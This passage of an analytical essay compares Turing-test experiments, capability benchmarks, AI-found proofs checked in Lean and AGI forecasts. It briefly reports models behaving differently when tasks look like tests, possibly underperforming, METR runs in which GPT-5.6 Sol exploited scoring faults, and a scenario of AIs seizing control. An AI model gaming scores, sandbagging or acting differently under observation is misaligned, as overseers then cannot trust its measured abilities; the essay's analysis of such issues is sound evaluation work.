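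Each of the 185 participants played once. The contestants sat in one room and the interrogator in another, with a laptop for each conversation. Everyone practised with the chat program first, and the interrogators also practised following two conversations at once. Interrogators could question the contestants for as long as they wanted, and ended the game by sticking a note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and "HUMAN" on the other. Turing had said in 1952 that his jurors should not be experts on machines, so the researchers did not let people from computer science or philosophy take part in the games that included a computer.

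The computer player was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Its prompt contained a description of a student at the university and instructions to use formal language, keep answers to two sentences or fewer and make frequent grammatical errors. The interrogators identified it correctly in 36 of the 37 games, or 97% (d′ of about 2.7). In the other version, they correctly identified the man and the woman in 16 of 37 games, or 43%, which is no better than chance.

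By Turing's original comparison, GPT-4-Turbo failed badly, because interrogators were wrong in 57% of the man-and-woman games and in only 3% of the games with the model. In the other experiment, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 won more than 57% of their games, and Llama won slightly fewer. But that experiment had different interrogators and a different setting, and the 57% is only a rough standard. It comes from 37 games, so the true error rate in the man-and-woman game could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 72%.

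The two teams' experiments differ in almost every respect except that both used three players.

| | Jones and Bergen | Temtsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | GPT-4.5, Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-5 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Character | Introverted young person who uses slang | Student who writes formally but makes grammatical errors |
| Time | 5 minutes at most, or exactly 15 | No limit; median of 12 minutes |
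| Setting | Online | Laboratory, after practice |
| Rounds per participant | Eight, or four in the long version | One |
| Standard for success | Win rate of 50% | The man-and-woman game |
| Interrogators correct | 27% to 44% | 97% |

Temtsin and colleagues say it is premature to claim that language models have passed the Turing test, and suggest that their result may apply to other models. The result is strong evidence about GPT-4-Turbo with that prompt, but much weaker evidence about GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which they did not test.

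### One player at a time

Other researchers have used the simpler two-party test, with a single partner to judge. The largest was an online game called *Human or Not?*, in which more than 1.5 million people held two-minute chats with either another player or one of several language models. According to *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), players were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when their partner was a bot, so they were more accurate with human partners. Temtsin and colleagues note that because both partners in a chat were trying to identify each other, some people pretended to be bots for fun, which Turing's version of the game gave nobody a reason to do.

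*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Bergen and two colleagues, 2025) reported a two-party experiment with five-minute conversations. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, and GPT-4o reached 77% in a further study. The prompt again described a young person who was "kind of sassy", didn't know much and was bad at maths. Temtsin and colleagues compare this character with Eugene Goostman, because both give the machine an excuse for weak answers.

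In a two-party test, 50% isn't the mark of an indistinguishable machine, because judges don't call every real person human. The right comparison is with the rate for people. In Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?* (2024), as Wellyanto and colleagues report, interrogators called the best version of GPT-4 human 49.7% of the time, against 66% for real people. For two-party tests,

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of humans called human) − Φ⁻¹(share of machines called human),

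which gives 0.41 − (−0.01), or about 0.42. The judges could tell the two apart to some extent. If the same judges had met both players side by side, the model predicts that they would have picked the human about 62% of the time.

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a preprint by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues revised in September 2025, extended the idea beyond live conversation. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. Three involved language (captioning a picture, associating words and holding a conversation) and three involved vision (estimating colours, listing the objects in a picture and predicting where someone would look). In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges decided whether single responses came from a person or a machine.

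| Language task | Human responses judged human | AI responses judged AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning a picture | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Associating words | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |

The human judges did only slightly better than the 50% average expected from guessing. They labelled most responses human, whether a person or a machine had written them. Their labels in the conversation task give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.34. Telling the judges in advance that half the responses came from people made no significant difference.

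Zhang and colleagues also found almost no relation between how well a system imitated people and how well it scored on standard measures of AI performance. This agrees with the result for ELIZA and GPT-4o, and it comes from many more systems and several kinds of task. For example, Blenderbot, a chatbot from Meta, imitated people slightly better than ChatGPT-3.5 did. When two AI systems talked to each other, judges labelled Blenderbot's side of the conversation human 67% of the time, more often than they gave that label in conversations between two people.

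The judges in the conversation task read transcripts and couldn't ask anything. An earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), later revised to cover newer models, describes a small-scale test using a mobile app the researchers had built. A judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, then decided which was which after 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges. Letting judges ask questions had a large effect, and they were right every time. They could choose their own questions, and they could always compare the machine's answers with a person's, a comparison that only some of the transcripts allowed.

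### Imitating a particular person

A machine in the standard game can pretend to be anyone, including someone who knows little and says little. Wellyanto and colleagues removed that freedom in their Personal Imitation Game. The interrogator chats with two players who both claim to be the same person, someone the interrogator knows, and must decide which one is that person. The impersonator may be a friend or a machine. Unlike Turing's interrogator, this one can draw on years of acquaintance.

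A language-model system built to play one of the paper's authors had access to ten years of the author's messages and was tested on 20 friends and colleagues. When the system competed against the author, interrogators chose the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. When it competed against friends who were also pretending to be the author, interrogators chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds.

Neither result differs significantly from chance, as Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge. With 20 rounds, the interrogators' true success rate against the system could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The rules also made impersonation easier for the machine. The players discussed a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and interrogators couldn't ask unrelated personal questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would have ended most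 games at once. The experiment does at least use a suitable human standard, since it compares the machine with friends attempting the same impersonation.

### What changes the result

The effect of the prompt is clearest because Jones and Bergen varied it within one experiment while keeping the model and rules the same. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and Llama's by 18. The difference in prompts may also explain much of the disagreement with Temtsin and colleagues, who told their model to write formally, much as people expect an AI to write. The closest match to their set-up in Jones and Bergen's experiment is GPT-4o with the plain prompt, which interrogators caught in 79% of its games. That is much closer to Temtsin and colleagues' 97% than GPT-4.5's results are. The practice, the quiet laboratory, the older model and the extra time could all have contributed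 to the remaining gap.

Temtsin and colleagues emphasise time, arguing that a short limit makes interrogators hurry and may explain why other experiments reported a pass. Their own evidence for this is weak. The length of a game did not significantly predict whether the interrogator was right, and interrogators were right in all of the few games that ended within five minutes. But these results don't show that time is irrelevant. Interrogators who quickly spotted the machine had no reason to continue, and with only one wrong answer in the computer games, there was very little variation to analyse.

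The fifteen-minute study is more informative, because most of the interrogators in New Zealand took less than fifteen minutes to catch GPT-4-Turbo. If time were the main cause, the people who had fifteen minutes with GPT-5 and Llama should have caught them too. Extra time may still help interrogators somewhat. Among Prolific workers, Llama's win rate with the persona fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%, though either drop could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also found that the best language models imitated people less well in conversations of 48 messages than in shorter ones. None of these experiments tested a conversation of several hours, which is closer to what Dennett and Harnad had in mind.

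The effect of having a human to compare the machine with is harder to isolate. GPT-4o won 77% of the time in a two-party test with a persona and 21% in a three-party test without one, but those tests differed in both prompt and format. The perfect score in the mobile app suggests that comparison helps a great deal, although those judges could also ask questions. Comparison didn't help the interrogators who questioned GPT-4.5 with its persona. It cancels a general readiness to see minds, as Proudfoot argued, but it can't correct an interrogator who looks for the wrong signs. Someone who thinks slang and typing errors reveal a human will choose the player who has more of them.

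Ordinary familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make interrogators more accurate. In all three of their studies, Jones and Bergen found no link between interrogators' accuracy and how much they said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. Expertise may help, since the 33 AI experts who took Zhang and colleagues' language tests recognised machine-written responses more accurately than other judges did. None of the three-party experiments included such experts, extra pay for correct answers or practice with feedback. Jones and Bergen propose all three for future work.

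Knowing the person can help an interrogator, as can knowing the machine. The undergraduates were better interrogators than the Prolific workers against every machine, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Wellyanto and colleagues describe the Individual Turing Test, another project, in which a volunteer's acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from the volunteer. The machine imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

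Zhang and colleagues trained simple machine-learning programs to tell human responses from AI ones, and the programs did far better than the human judges. The AI responses still differed from people's in ways that most human readers didn't notice.

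## Whether tests of capability do better than tests of imitation

GPT-4o and ELIZA won about the same share of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, yet only GPT-4o can write a working program. A capability test would separate the two, because it scores success at tasks and ignores resemblance to a human. Whether the program runs doesn't depend on how anyone feels about its author. A machine can also show strengths in a capability test that it would have to hide in Turing's game.

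A capability test is still behavioural, though. A correct answer doesn't show how a system found it, so Searle's objection still applies. The test avoids Block's objection only if no stored table could cover its problems.

The problems in a capability test have to be new to the system, because a pupil who has seen the exam paper can get full marks without knowing the subject. Success also has to carry over from one kind of task to another, or it shows only a single skill. The score also has to measure the ability the test is named after. A system may be able to pass a "reasoning" test by choosing the longest option, if the right answer tends to be the longest. The *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues relies on results from such tests, so the strength of its argument depends on how well they meet these conditions.

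### How a score can mislead

Developers train language models on so much text that questions from published tests, with their answers, easily get in. Researchers call this contamination. If a fraction *c* of the questions were in the training text and the model answers all of those from memory, and if it can really solve a fraction *p* of the rest, then

score = c + (1 − c) × p.

Suppose that 30% of the questions leaked and the model can solve half of the others. It scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50, or 65%, although it would have scored 50% without the leak. Testers can keep some questions secret, or write new ones after training has ended, and see whether the score drops. This detects training on the exact questions better than training on close imitations.

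Errors in the answer key distort scores in the other direction. If 20 answers in a key of 200 are wrong, a perfect solver gets 90%. A system that scores 97% on that test has matched some of the wrong answers, which suggests that it had seen the key or makes some of the same mistakes as the people who wrote it. Near the top of the scale, a test with errors can rank a worse system above a better one.

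A model may also behave differently when something about a task marks it as a test, such as an artificial setting or a puzzle with one neat answer. It may take more care than it would in ordinary use, or do worse than it could. Training can cause this without any wish to deceive, by linking features of a task to certain behaviour, much as it links a question in French to an answer in French. The score then reflects how the model behaves in tests rather than in ordinary use, and adding more questions of the same sort won't correct that.

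### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments that one of Newport's readers mentioned, makes memorised answers less useful. It consists of small games without instructions, and a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

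Both scores came from the same model, but with different harnesses, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. The lower score came from the Foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher score came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text available to the model at each step. A long game produces more text than a model can use well, so what the harness keeps affects how well the model plays.

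Even the 62.7% score depended on outside help, because the model used the standard harness and couldn't have played without one. A higher score with a different harness can still be to the model's credit, just as we credit a person who does better at a long task by keeping notes. But if a harness contained advice about the particular games, much of the credit would belong to whoever wrote the advice.

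Two further trials would help to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. A tester could run a much weaker model in the better harness, much as Jones and Bergen included ELIZA in their Turing test, to see how much the result depends on the software. Using the same harness on unrelated tasks would show whether it helps in general or only with these games. Both existing figures measure a model and its software together. Until the trials are run, the lower figure is better for comparing companies' models, because it holds the software constant, and the higher one is a better guide to what people can achieve with Astra and suitable software.

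### Between 11 and 270 hours

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability in units of human working time. It gives a model tasks that take skilled people anywhere from seconds to many hours, and fits a curve to the results. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

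In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. "Cheating" here means getting credit in a way that the task's authors had ruled out, such as by exploiting a fault in the scoring program, and need not imply guilt or intent.

A simplified version of the curve shows how a scoring rule can make a 24-fold difference. Let *h* be the horizon and *t* the length of a task, and suppose that the success rate is

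p = h ÷ (h + t), so that h = t × p ÷ (1 − p).

METR's own curve has a similar shape, but METR estimates its steepness from the data. The success rates below are invented.

| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 11 hours |
| 80% | 64 hours |
| 90% | 144 hours |
| 95% | 304 hours |

Between the last two rows, five more successes in every hundred runs double the horizon. So when a model succeeds at nearly every task, how a few doubtful runs are scored can determine its estimated horizon. METR had said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 270-hour figure is therefore extrapolated far beyond that limit, and METR did not consider the June estimates robust.

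No scoring rule removes the difficulty. Counting a run in which the model cheated as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody has tested. Leaving such runs out would bias the sample if the model cheats mostly on hard tasks. A user who needs the work done has good reason to count cheating as failure, but the resulting score mixes what the model can do with how it goes about it.

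### What a checked proof settles

Mathematics avoids several of these problems. An open question has no answer key to leak, and a proof either works or doesn't. For very long proofs, mathematicians increasingly rely on proof assistants, programs that check whether each step follows from the ones before. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* imagines a letter from a stranger in the Indian city of Erode that claims to contain a proof. A mathematician might need hours to find out whether it is brilliant or nonsense. Once someone had translated the argument into code, a proof assistant could check it regardless of who sent it.

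In Lean, the best-known proof assistant, a small piece of code called the kernel checks the proofs. The kernel follows fixed logical rules and uses none of a language model's statistical methods. Programmers have also written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Both points address the worry, considered in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, that one computer is just checking another's work.

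OpenAI announced the first of the year's two most famous results on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down by reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it can. The proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force, one of the versions of the problem the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts for its million-dollar Millennium Prize. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working as agents, found the argument 88 hours after the first copy started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

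OpenAI published a written paper as well as the Lean code, and the two don't match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found an estimate in the paper that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the code requires five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere they found a different bound, reached by a different argument. Their simplest example of how this can happen is the claim that

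p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true. They gave Astra a false proof of it, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for that proof in Lean. Astra returned a valid proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The code passed the check, but this did nothing to rescue the argument it was supposed to translate.

A successful check therefore supports the theorem, but the written proof still needs ordinary review. Bastounis and his co-authors do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

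On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that a certain function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. If the hypothesis is true, mathematicians know much more about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and a short note instead of a conventional paper. An expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* thought the note read as if "an insane person" had written it, and said the Lean code was the only reason to take the claim seriously.

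The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after checking for four possible faults.

| Possible fault | How they excluded it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't the real hypothesis | It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| The code doesn't run | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
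| The code proves some other theorem | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The checker accepts an invalid step | Several checkers, written in different languages, accepted the proof |

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The remaining risks, both remote, are that all these programs share an unnoticed bug, or that experts have misread a statement they had studied long before anyone had a reason to distort it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the certificate covers the original hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version.

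Within five days, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a team at Anthropic working with Claude had cut the code to 76,000 lines, and the shorter version also passed independent checks. Human understanding of the proof lags behind this checking. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the central argument in 15 steps. Two reconstructions in ordinary mathematical language run to more than 1,000 pages each, but AI did much of the writing, and by the start of December nobody had completed a full independent human review.

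Other claims from the same autumn have been checked to different degrees. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University say they have proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted in the week after the announcement that they had not yet released a numerical certificate on which their proof depends. OpenAI also claims to have solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics is mathematically sound. Five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November. They checked that the Lean code matched the problem but wrote "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.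 By contrast, human experts have already worked through an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, the subject of Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

### What the proofs show about the prover

These results are much harder to explain away than a high score on a published test. Claude could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one. Millions of blind guesses checked by Lean would not have produced one either. There are far too many possible texts to try, which is also why Block's table can't be built, and almost none of them are proofs. A system that reaches a valid proof of this length must have some way of finding promising steps.

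Novelty is still a matter of degree. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy behind the September results to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had built similar breakdowns by stacking infinitely many layers of smooth flow. They could not keep the outside force smooth, and the AI proofs overcame that obstacle. Alpöge and Buckmaster had used OpenAI's products in their own work on related equations. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. It calls it "unlikely" that de-identified data from their use helped improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out. So contamination can be an issue even for an unsolved problem. But partial ideas are far from a finished proof, and human mathematicians build on each other's ideas too.

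The question of what to credit is larger here than on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, gave groups of agents different versions of it, moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and passed useful ideas between groups. If all 10,000 agents had run for the whole 88 hours, they would have done a century of continuous work. Alpöge says that he chose the approach and steered towards a simpler case he understood, after which Claude "far outpaced me". He admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, which is useful evidence that Claude did them itself, because he can hardly have supplied steps he doesn't understand.

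The proofs also don't establish a success rate. OpenAI had its agents work on every open Millennium problem and a few others, then concentrated on the one that was going well. A single solution shows that the system could solve that problem with those resources, but not how often it would solve others of similar difficulty.

The largest gap in capability tests is that they may not show whether an ability transfers to other kinds of task. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so that a model could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. In mathematics, unlike wedding planning, a system can find out quickly and reliably whether an attempt has worked. A proof therefore doesn't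 show how well the same model performs without such a check.

### Moving the bar

Defenders of machine intelligence complain that critics say only a real mind could do some task and then, once a machine does it, decide that the task never needed a mind. Chess is the usual example. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* recalls that when Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the win set off a flurry of headlines about whether the machine was truly intelligent. Few people now regard skill at chess as proof of general intelligence.

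The critics had a good reason to change their minds. Deep Blue could play chess and nothing else, which showed that a machine without general intelligence can pass the chess test. In terms of the earlier Bayesian example, people had put the false-positive rate at perhaps 1% and learned that it was far higher. Solving a test can show that it measured less than people thought, and it would then be unreasonable to keep trusting it.

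A critic who downgrades a test after a machine passes it needs independent evidence that the machine lacks what the test was meant to detect. If the only reason to downgrade the test is that a machine passed it, then no machine could ever count as intelligent, whatever the evidence. With Deep Blue the evidence was plain, because it could only play chess. Current language models are a harder case because the same model may prove theorems, write programs and discuss Dickens, so a critic has to say what it can't do.

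Some responses to the Riemann proof are about the purpose of mathematics rather than what AI can do. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a triumph of helicopter technology but "nothing to do with mountaineering". If mathematics is a human practice whose purpose is understanding, she has a point, and 17 million lines of code don't yet provide much understanding. But the helicopter would still reach the summit, so her comparison isn't evidence against AI's capability. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, concludes nearly the opposite, that AI has overtaken people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". That also goes too far, because it rests on a few problems, one of them solved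 with an expert's guidance.

Writing predictions down beforehand makes it harder for either side to change its story later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, grants that one could reasonably have asked whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it, but says this excuse fails for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Forecasters hadn't thought it easy either. Understanding AI reports that a panel of experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted Riemann proof in 2050. Anyone who now says the problem never required much intelligence has to explain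 why so few people said so before.

Tao had also said in March that he thought a proof would need either "a new type of mathematics" or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. Rubinstein describes the November proof as unexpectedly linking the distribution of primes to elliptic curves, which number theorists usually study for other reasons. If other experts agree that the link is new, the proof will have met a condition Tao set eight months before it appeared.

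## Which forecasts the charge of anthropomorphism weakens

The charge of anthropomorphism can undermine a forecast that a machine will turn on its makers out of resentment by 2030, because that forecast assumes a great deal about what the machine wants. It doesn't affect a forecast that the same machine will prove a certain theorem by that year, which requires no assumption about what the machine wants.

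Some forecasts use resemblance to a human as their milestone, while others extend a measured trend in the tasks machines can do. The forecasts most vulnerable to the charge of anthropomorphism assume that machines will have human motives, or that a machine's abilities will rise together as a person's usually do.

### Turing's own forecast

Turing's prediction of 1950 is the best-known forecast of human resemblance. It had four parts that later events can test.

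| What Turing predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Success by about 2000 | Missed by at least 14 years |
| An average interrogator is right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | Met: interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with its persona were right 27% of the time |
| About 10⁹ bits of storage | Llama-3.1-405B takes up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits |
| People speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction | Missed by 2000, and still doubtful in 2026 |

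How late Turing's forecast came true depends on whether Eugene Goostman's result in 2014 counts. Jones and Bergen's controlled experiments came about 25 years after Turing's date, and even Llama with the plain prompt met his standard in them. But ELIZA also nearly met it with one group of interrogators, so his forecast could almost have come true by 2000 for reasons that had little to do with progress in AI.

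Llama takes up roughly 6,500 times the storage that Turing expected, though a smaller program might also succeed. Turing was more accurate about the method. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, which is closer to how developers make language models than writing every rule by hand.

The prediction about language is the hardest to judge. People casually say that a chatbot is thinking, but when Chen and colleagues claimed in *Nature* that current models have general intelligence, many philosophers contradicted them.

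None of these failures comes from anthropomorphism. Turing predicted that a machine would resemble a person in conversation, and an experimenter can test that without deciding what else the machine is like. The charge of anthropomorphism would apply to someone who concluded that a machine that passed a five-minute conversation test must also have a person's common sense or loyalties.

### The bet for 2029

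In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on a much harder version of the Turing test. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, bet that a computer will have passed it by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet that none will have. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

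*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules for the test. In each trial, three judges interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours per trial. The judges must not know the human candidates, even by reputation, and all the candidates may invent their life histories. The human candidates must not be enhanced by machine intelligence, so they cannot ask a chatbot for help.

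The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. A computer exactly as convincing as the people would meet the ranking condition at least half the time.

The rules leave one important gap. A session must include at least three trials, but the rules don't say how many of them the computer has to pass. Suppose that each judge independently takes the computer for a human with probability *q*. The chance that at least two of the three do so is

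3q² − 2q³,

which is about 0.22 when q is 0.3. If success in any one of three trials were enough, the chance of meeting this first condition would rise to about 0.52. If the computer had to succeed in all three, it would fall to about 0.01. A committee with one member from each side and a third in the middle will settle such details.

The published experiments don't decide the bet, because their longest fixed games lasted fifteen minutes and the bet requires a session under the committee's rules. Kurzweil also declined to claim an easy win with Eugene Goostman. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking, posted a transcript to show why, and expected a long period of dubious claims about passing. The bet was still open in September 2025, when forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85%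 chance of winning.

Under Kurzweil's rules, a computer counts as having demonstrated "human-level intelligence" if judges cannot reliably tell it from a human. Anyone who thinks the judges may be reading a mind into the machine can reject this inference and still agree about who won the bet.

### Turing tests inside the Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website that collects and combines people's forecasts. Journalists often quote its dates for AGI but less often mention that both of its main AGI questions include a Turing test.

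The easier question concerns the first "weakly general" AI system. An early wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single unified system to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on questions that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
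- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

Leading models now prove theorems that nobody had proved before, so the SAT is unlikely to be the obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test*, a forum post, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only one in which someone actively tries to make the machine fail. No program ever won the silver medal, and the competition's final year, 2019, had no judges. Someone would have to recreate the contest to show that a system could win it.

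The harder question concerns the first "general" AI system, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the players may send pictures and sound as well as text, and the judges must ask difficult questions that favour the human. It must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car when connected to suitable robotic equipment, answer questions across many fields with 90% accuracy, and solve programming problems.

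A capable system could fail such a Turing test for reasons unrelated to intelligence. If a judge asked for something that the developer's rules forbid, a commercial model would refuse, and the refusal would reveal that it was a machine. Developers could remove the refusals and train the model to pass as human, but they have little reason to. The date when a machine passes therefore depends partly on whether anyone wants to build one for that purpose.

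*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds the harder definition both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind, so a system might do office work or help with science long before it can assemble the car, and it could even prove the Riemann hypothesis without qualifying. The definition also doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could qualify and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

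### Extending a trend

Forecasts based on task performance avoid imitation altogether. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated that the time horizon of leading models, the length of task they complete half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and perhaps faster in 2024. If H₀ is today's horizon and *d* is the doubling time, the forecast for a time *t* from now is

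H = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ d).

Suppose the horizon is 10 hours. Reaching 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes four doublings. That is 28 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 16 months if it doubles every four.

The formula doesn't refer to a mind or to resemblance, so the charge of anthropomorphism doesn't apply to it, but the forecast is open to other objections. The trend may slow down, a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs, and tasks that a program can score may be easier for machines than ordinary work. The forecast also depends on which measurement is used. METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 hours and more than 270 hours, differ by at least 4.6 doublings. Choosing one over the other moves any date calculated from the trend by about a year and a half at the faster rate and more than two and a half years at the slower one.

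The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also expects AI systems to take over AI research and speed up all later progress. This is an assumption about how hard further progress becomes, not about whether the systems resemble people. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports the group's estimate that superintelligence could emerge within 1 to 10 years.

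The group has also changed its dates in response to evidence. FutureSearch compared how well-known forecasters had revised their estimates and found that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had moved theirs later, as had several others between 2025 and 2026. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 then moved theirs earlier.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, extends a trend and also describes AIs that come to pursue aims their developers didn't choose. Its dates don't depend on that part of the story, but its prediction that such AIs might seize control does, so that prediction needs separate evidence.

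### How the definition moves the date

Differences in wording produce much of the apparent disagreement over when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, give 2047.

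The words "if that happens" make the 2050 date conditional on AGI arriving at all, to which the experts' median answer gives an 80% chance. If the median answers are treated as one person's beliefs, the probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the date must be late enough to include 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8) of the cases in which AGI arrives. The experts put 50% of those cases before 2050 and 75% before 2065, so by interpolation AGI is more likely than not to have arrived by about 2057.

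In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labor" means that, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

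The 69-year gap between the task and occupation forecasts is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because both definitions concern what machines could do. The most likely explanation is that "occupation" makes people picture surgeons and plumbers at work, while "task" brings to mind something smaller.

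| Who answered | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, with a silver-medal Turing test | September 2027 |
| Respondents to a survey on AI progress in 2025 | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
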